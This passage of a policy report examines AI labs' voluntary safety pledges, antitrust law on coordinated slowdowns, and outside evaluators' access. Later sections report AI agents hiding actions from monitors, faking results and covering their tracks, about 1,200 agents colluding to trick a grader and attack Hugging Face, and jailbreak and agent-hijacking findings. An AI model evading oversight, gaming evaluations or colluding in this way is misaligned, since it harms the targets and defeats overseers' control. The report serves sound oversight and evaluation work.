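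These pauses show that a laboratory can stop for weeks while its rivals carry on, but not that it would stop because a model had become too capable, the situation the old pause pledge covered. Each pause followed an incident that had already embarrassed the company, and the company itself decided how much to stop and when to restart.

### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have a longer record of voluntary commitments. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s in response to the Bhopal disaster. Members of the main trade association had to accept the programme's codes of practice. But during its first decade, nobody outside the industry certified that members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that fell behind.

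*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox could follow both groups from 1987 to 1996 because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members may have differed from non-members in ways that such a comparison misses. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two studies published in 2013. They found that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut its accidents by roughly two-thirds. This makes sense if companies mostly keep the promises that protect them. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine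 emissions mainly harm the neighbours.

AI laboratories resemble chemical companies in that a disaster at one can hurt them all. But chemical companies competed in mature markets, where nobody expected a few months' delay to decide who would dominate the industry. AI laboratories may therefore be more tempted to break their promises. They would also be harder to catch, because no law makes them report anything as easy to compare as tonnes of a toxic chemical.

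The American nuclear industry's experience was much better. Its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees studied INPO through interviews and internal documents for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the fear that one more serious accident, at anyone's plant, would end the industry. INPO's teams, which included experienced staff on loan from other utilities, inspected and graded every plant. INPO kept the grades from the public but revealed them to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where the worst performers had to face their peers.

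Rees found that INPO changed how the utilities ran their plants. Emergency shutdowns fell sharply in the 1980s. However, every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so he had no comparison group, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time.

The Commission was also essential to INPO's influence. INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years that the plant was badly run, but the company did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter about the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked on most utilities, but at Peach Bottom INPO succeeded only after the regulator had acted.

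The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most hopeful precedent for an AI industry body, but it is a poor test of whether promises survive competition, because most utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies whose prices the state set. A utility could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a neighboring utility, and it could share what it learned without helping a rival. Inspectors also knew what a well-run reactor looked like, whereas experts still disagree about what would make a frontier model safe.

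### Goodwill or the shadow of hierarchy

Among the leading laboratories, promises to publish something have lasted best, and promises to add safeguards have lasted fairly well. Anthropic added the stronger protections that its policy required for more dangerous models, which cost it money, but it kept its place in the race. Promises to stop unilaterally have not lasted, nor have some promises to turn down business. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models, and the Future of Life Institute records that each reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

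In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and gave up the contract rather than drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The shadow of hierarchy can't explain why it kept this commitment, because the state was pushing it to do the opposite. The company may have acted from conviction, or it may have feared losing staff and customers who cared about those limits.

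Laboratories' promises and the threat of law usually encourage the same behavior, so it is hard to tell which one a company is responding to. Researchers could learn more by looking at moments when the threat changed. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, three weeks before the administration that had obtained the commitments left office. If researchers scored the same companies again on the same 30 items, lower scores would suggest that the companies had been responding to pressure from Washington. If scores did not fall, the reason could be goodwill or the state and European laws that arrived in the meantime.

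Illinois's audit requirement allows a cleaner comparison because it applies only to developers above a revenue threshold. If developers just below the threshold buy audits of the same quality, they have a reason other than Illinois law, possibly customer demand. If they don't, the larger companies' audits are probably a response to the law.

The best evidence about the pauses is in the companies' internal records. Emails and minutes from July and August would show whether OpenAI's safety staff asked for a halt before its lawyers did, and whether anyone worked out how much ground the company would lose to Anthropic. The FTC may be able to compel OpenAI to produce them.

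## May rival laboratories lawfully agree to slow down?

Antitrust law was no obstacle when OpenAI paused training in August, because the company decided alone. Its rules on cooperation apply only when competitors act together, as many people at the laboratories now want to do.

### Amodei's second step

The most detailed request came on 12 September 2026 from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing ability to build its own successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents could do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't want to halt training.

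His plan has three steps. First, each laboratory would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step is the one that requires rivals to agree with each other. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of it are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The law firm Holland & Knight quotes a footnote in which he specifies "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he also wrote that government need not join the discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".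 A waiver for conversations is a much smaller request than permission to limit progress, but people on both sides of the debate tend to conflate the two.

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry should pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

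### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. They decide whether a restraint is unreasonable in one of two ways.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", meaning that a court will not consider any justification for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A laboratory would much rather defend a slowdown under the rule of reason, because under the per se rule it couldn't argue that the slowdown made people safer.

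An agreed slowdown can look like a limit on output. If five laboratories agree to release their next models a year late, customers get weaker models for that year than competition would have given them, just as they would get less bread if five bakeries agreed to bake fewer loaves. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, describes a coordinated pause as in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. But courts usually reserve per se treatment for arrangements they know well, and they have no experience of a pause triggered by a dangerous AI model. A judge could reasonably apply either the per se rule or the rule of reason.

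Laboratories that agree to slow down might still lose in court even if the rule of reason applies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because, under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that its agreement is good for competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court also warned that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

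The engineers' rule was broader than a pause would need to be, since it covered simple projects as well as risky ones. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently if it began only when a model failed a test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from a laboratory. But he does not think a laboratory's lawyers could rely on that leniency.

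The lawyers could also argue that safety protects competition. A catastrophe might destroy several competitors, or provoke a panic that closed the market to all of them, so preventing it would preserve competition. And if customers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a common minimum standard might help careful companies compete with careless ones. These arguments fit the rule of reason better than the engineers' defence did. They work well for a standard that every model must meet, but less well for an agreement that slows down safe and dangerous models alike.

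### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in California. They claim that the companies' agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. CBS News quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

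The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). American courts have long let competitors lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition.

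To win, the subscribers must first prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that they behaved alike. The agreement need not be in writing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred one after a cinema manager sent the same proposal to eight film distributors and they went along with it. Amodei's essay was also an open invitation, and three rivals welcomed it within a day, but it is harder to say what they accepted. Musk's three words don't commit his company to any limit, and Altman's clearest promise was about evaluators, who don't reduce anyone's output.

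The subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation. The consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers might likewise have to show that better models would have reached them sooner.

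In November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That procedural ruling doesn't show whether the companies made a deal.

A successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times the loss. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a slowdown cost them 5% of what they paid. The loss is $600 million, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. Laboratories with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could pay that. An injunction ending the slowdown may be a greater threat to them, as may criminal prosecution, which the Justice Department uses against clear cartels. Felstead adds that even a laboratory that would eventually win has to consider years of litigation, including suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow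 federal policy.

### Four kinds of agreement

Sharing data about vulnerabilities is the safest form of cooperation under antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could exchange technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk if the sharing was properly designed. Most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange is similar. If Google tells OpenAI about a jailbreak, each company still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. The risk rises when the warning concerns an unreleased model. A company that warns a rival that its model due in March can help design a pathogen also reveals what it plans to release and when. The companies could reduce that risk by having an intermediary remove names and dates before passing the warning on.

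A common test protocol should also be lawful if each laboratory decides for itself what to do with the results. Courts normally judge standard-setting under the rule of reason, and they worry most about standards that keep competitors out. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to their actions. A test that only the largest laboratories could afford, or one designed so that freely downloadable models would fail, could lead to a similar lawsuit.

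Capability checkpoints are harder to classify. Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws without help at a certain success rate. Its developer would need specified alignment certificates before developing the model further or releasing it. The rule resembles a product safety standard if it restricts only the model that reached the checkpoint, but it looks much more like a limit on output if one laboratory's result also stops its rivals.

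Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of the second kind, which Felstead summarises. Laboratories test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The laboratories then investigate the danger, find ways to reduce it, and resume work once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the laboratories commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause under public pressure, there is little risk. A formal agreement to pause together could be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Commitments, notifications, inspections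 and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this sort. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI has said it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an illegal agreement, although the terms are so vague that OpenAI may never have to carry it out.

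A cap on training compute carries the most legal risk. Suppose five laboratories agree to limit the computing power each uses on any training run for a year. The limit would apply whether or not anyone's model was dangerous, and it would restrict an input that largely determines how good the next models are. Outsiders can check a number more easily than they can check whether a model is aligned, which would help with the assurance problem. But a plaintiff could use the same number to show exactly what the companies had agreed.

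### Routes to legal certainty

Joint safety testing might qualify for protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead explains that the Act guarantees that qualifying joint ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss. That limit would reduce damages in the example above from $1.8 billion to $600 million. However, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress allow restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, if they are temporary and open to review.

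The laboratories could also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the Department would state whether it intended to challenge the plan. The Department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that four weeks later the Department withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote. Thirty-nine years would be long enough for most pacing agreements, but the laboratories can't know in advance how long their own letter would last.

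General guidance would help everyone without requiring each group to apply for its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to cause harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as outdated, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. In 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacements, and several people asked them to protect safety work by AI laboratories. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress.

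By early December neither agency appeared to have issued antitrust guidance or a review letter on AI safety. The Justice Department announced AI guidance on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors will assess companies' compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). New guidance modelled on the 2014 cybersecurity statement would probably cover jailbreaks and other threats but, according to Mondaq, would not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

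Congress could go further and exempt certain conduct from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already does this for companies that exchange cyber threat information. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act covers some research shared between laboratories, but would prefer that Congress say so explicitly. Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, so an exemption may not be permanent.

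An older law, the Defense Production Act, might allow more than any of these without a new vote in Congress. It lets the president ask companies to make "voluntary agreements" when conditions may threaten national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Act was designed to support production, so using it to slow production would be a stretch. The attorney general would also have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. But the Act shows that a government can convene competitors and give them some legal protection.

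Finally, government could limit the pace of development by law. Companies that slow down together because the law requires it aren't conspiring. Amodei (2026) moved towards this option in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His second step now has democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and he proposes legislation that would include pacing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Several bipartisan bills would require audits or tests before release, but they had not become law by late November, according to Tam in *United States*.

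| Route | Could it cover sharing vulnerabilities? | Could it cover a compute cap? | Who could still sue over covered conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research Act | Yes, within a qualifying joint venture | No | Anyone, but usually only for actual losses |
| Business review letter | Yes | In theory, but the Department would probably refuse | Subscribers, states and, if it changed its mind, the Department |
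| Agency guidance | Yes | Probably not | Subscribers and states |
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps | Perhaps | Anyone, but the companies would have a defence |
| New exemption | Yes | Only if Congress included it | Nobody, unless Congress allowed it |
| Binding rules on pace | Not their purpose | Yes | Nobody, for simply obeying the rules |

None of these American measures would bind the European Union, where the laboratories also sell their models. EU law bans agreements that limit technical development, and Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports an official's reminder that the Commission doesn't need to show a formal agreement; an exchange of information can be enough. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an arrangement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The carmakers had met to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust, and agreed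 not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. This suggests that AI laboratories may share a safety test but should not agree to limit themselves to passing it. EU law can also excuse an agreement whose benefits outweigh its harms, but consumers must get a fair share of those benefits and the restriction must be indispensable.

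### Whether an exemption is needed

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty itself does harm, because a cautious company may avoid cooperation that a court would have allowed. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, possibly because they feared antitrust scrutiny of anything deeper. They may equally have wanted to keep unreleased models secret from a competitor. This fear is hard to measure, since a project that lawyers stop usually leaves no public trace. Despite any such fear, the heads of rival laboratories publicly supported a slowdown on the same day.

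Antitrust officials past and present are mostly unconvinced. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the combination to keep newcomers out. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, thinks existing law already deals with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern, according to Mondaq.

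These are good answers to a request for permission to talk, but they don't address an agreed limit on capabilities, which Kanter seems to regard as both unnecessary and cartel-like. Whether such a limit is unnecessary depends on how competition affects the laboratories. If each can be careful on its own, society loses nothing when the law bans a joint slowdown. But if each would slow down only if the others did, as many of their employees believe, the law may be blocking the most useful agreement they could make.

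It is reasonable to suspect a cartel, though. In the original game of pacing and racing, two laboratories each get 4 if both pace and 2 if both race, and an antitrust lawyer would ask where the extra 2 comes from. Some of it might come from a lower risk of disaster, which benefits everyone, and some from spending less on training while charging customers the same price. A real slowdown would probably have both effects, and the companies would have a strong incentive to mention only the lower risk.

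A slowdown could also help whoever is already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. This concern has a precedent in the American car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring, under the guise of joint research, to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

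Guidance has more support than an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, and some suggested review letters. One expert objected even to weighing safety against harm to competition, citing the engineers' case and warning that other political goals would follow. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

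The laboratories could test this by submitting a specific plan to the Department for a review letter. If the Department approved joint tests of unreleased models, for example, the laboratories would have less need for an exemption to do safety work. If it refused, or took a year to answer, Felstead's case would be stronger.

### Permission and reassurance

The law probably already allows laboratories to share information about vulnerabilities and agree on tests, so the state mostly needs to reassure them, and guidance would mainly help those with cautious lawyers. Whether checkpoints need legal protection depends on their design. A laboratory can set and publish its own checkpoint without asking anyone, but it would be unwise to promise its rivals that it will stop when they do unless it has legal protection.

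Laboratories need legal permission to agree on a compute cap, and an official's informal approval isn't enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up the price of petrol claimed that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had laid down for obtaining it. If the signatories of the White House accord agreed on a cap at their next meeting, the presence of officials wouldn't protect them either, unless the government was using a power that Congress had granted.

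The state lawmakers who asked the laboratories in September to immediately negotiate a pacing framework may therefore have asked for something that violates federal law. The laboratories could lawfully draft a framework together as a proposal to Congress, but agreeing to follow it before Congress acted would be much riskier.

In the meantime, each laboratory can announce what it would do alone. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such announcements can build confidence without an agreement, especially if they are specific about what would start and end a pause. But if five laboratories publish matching conditions after discussing them with one another, a court may decide that they have made an agreement.

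## Can private evaluators verify what laboratories do?

Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same is of little use unless somebody can check on those rivals. In the game with five rivals, a laboratory should pace only if it puts the chance that all five are pacing above two-thirds. Suppose all five have promised to pace, but each has an independent 20% chance of secretly racing. The chance that all five are honest is then only 33%. If inspectors who would catch half of all cheats visit every rival and find nothing, the chance rises to 55%, which is still too low. If they would catch 95% of cheats, it rises to 94%. To reach the threshold, inspectors would have to catch about two in three cheats, so they can miss some, but a cursory inspection would not be enough.

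### What inspectors need to see

To check whether a laboratory stayed under a cap on training compute, inspectors need records of every large training run, including runs on rented machines. They could then report the result without publishing the figures. To check whether training rewards bad behaviour, they also need the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

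Private evaluators can test a laboratory's safeguards by attacking them. In July and August 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

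Laboratories use their most capable models internally before release, so a test of the public version can miss a lot. Checking internal use requires logs of what the agents did and conversations with the staff who run them. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

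Investigating a serious incident requires even more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators could then find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and what in their training led to the behaviour.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Laboratories now offer some of this access to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are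 no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

METR joined in October. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic does not let them see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, although it says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

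Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic considers some details, such as those about compute and training, too sensitive to publish, so it shows them to evaluators who can publish their conclusions.

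Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review.

METR has since published reviews of two other sections of that risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, according to its list of updates. But it was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports long before it embedded staff there. For a pilot review in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It is too early to tell how much embedding adds to these reviews.

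### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will assess the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

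Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Its team of six will work for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the team may see training data, code and intermediate model versions, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI selects the employees the team can talk to. It may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

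Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. This may keep Apollo from reporting rumours as findings, but it makes an employee's tip hard to use when OpenAI holds the evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The agreements do fall short of the pledge, because they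 provide four months of work on agreed questions rather than continuing, employee-like access. But OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans longer engagements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Close to that of internal risk assessors | Agreed models, periods and questions |
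| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | METR's own findings, with narrow redactions | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact the evidence |
| Can the evaluator discuss redactions? | No | Yes | Yes |

Publication terms have improved quickly. As recently as June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

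Still, the laboratories choose their evaluators, and no law requires them to keep them. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could announce it, which would embarrass the company but would not restore the access.

### Who pays the evaluators

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published conditions for evaluators' independence. The researchers said laboratories should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

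Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic's page on an earlier partnership describes the two companies investing together in a centre inside Accenture to design products based on Claude. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. It says the work is too urgent to wait for another arrangement, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

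The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's announcement instead says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity.

The same article says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic says METR would use its own money for embedded work. These statements answer the charge that Anthropic pays METR, but not the concern about personal ties. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* also quotes a passage from METR's website acknowledging that Anthropic, OpenAI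 and others had given it computing credits for research.

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably has enough money to risk offending a laboratory. It depends on laboratories mainly for access, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism even if it never takes their money.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

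METR's most important investigation so far, into July's attack on Hugging Face, shows how much access matters. OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

OpenAI invited Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood contractor, to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although its agents had been breaking through other systems for about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators spent six days on site in total.

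The investigators still learned a lot. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal a test's solutions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators found about 1,200 agents had worked together to trick the automated system that graded them, and that the break-in became part of the agents' research into how to trick it. Some agents accepted failing their own tasks to help the rest. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not prevent agents from attacking the grader.

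The investigators could not read all the records in the time they had, so they relied heavily on AI agents. One of the models they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. A longer visit would have let the team check more of the records by hand, but probably not most of them.

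The one-week limit also seems to have excluded an important question about how OpenAI was managed. According to a UN scientific panel whose findings are summarised in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's own technical report covered the whole two months, but in less depth than METR covered its single week.

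METR could publish its findings, but OpenAI decided how to respond, and says it strengthened its security and monitoring. Public authorities have stronger powers. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments from it about safety decisions, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

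METR could investigate only because people knew about the attack. Congressman Suhas Subramanyam said he couldn't be sure the attack was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires reports of some critical incidents, but there is no general federal duty to report them.

### The government institutes

Government testers also need the laboratories' consent, because AISI and CAISI test frontier models under voluntary agreements. They published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level, and that jailbreaks got it to answer requests it should have refused.

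The institutes can find flaws that a laboratory has missed. In 2025, CAISI found two in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's other defences seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. This account comes from OpenAI's own *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), but the company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its product.

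Access to classified knowledge is the institutes' main potential advantage over METR. But Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, writes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to test models with that knowledge do not yet exist in usable form.

Government has no obvious funding advantage over private evaluators, at least in the United States. Britain launched the forerunner of its institute with £100 million in 2023, while Congress set aside at most $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Those figures are old, but METR recently raised seven times the American amount. If Anthropic and Accenture invest as much as they expect to, they will together spend at least $400 million a year.

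Neither institute can demand access to a model or stop its release. The June order to suspend Claude Fable 5 came from the Commerce Department, of which CAISI is a small part. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

Khan's comments come from her June 2026 clause-by-clause commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. Under that framework, CAISI's evaluations would be mandatory but could not block a release. Because developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, Khan concludes that the requirement would bind them only as far as CAISI had the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

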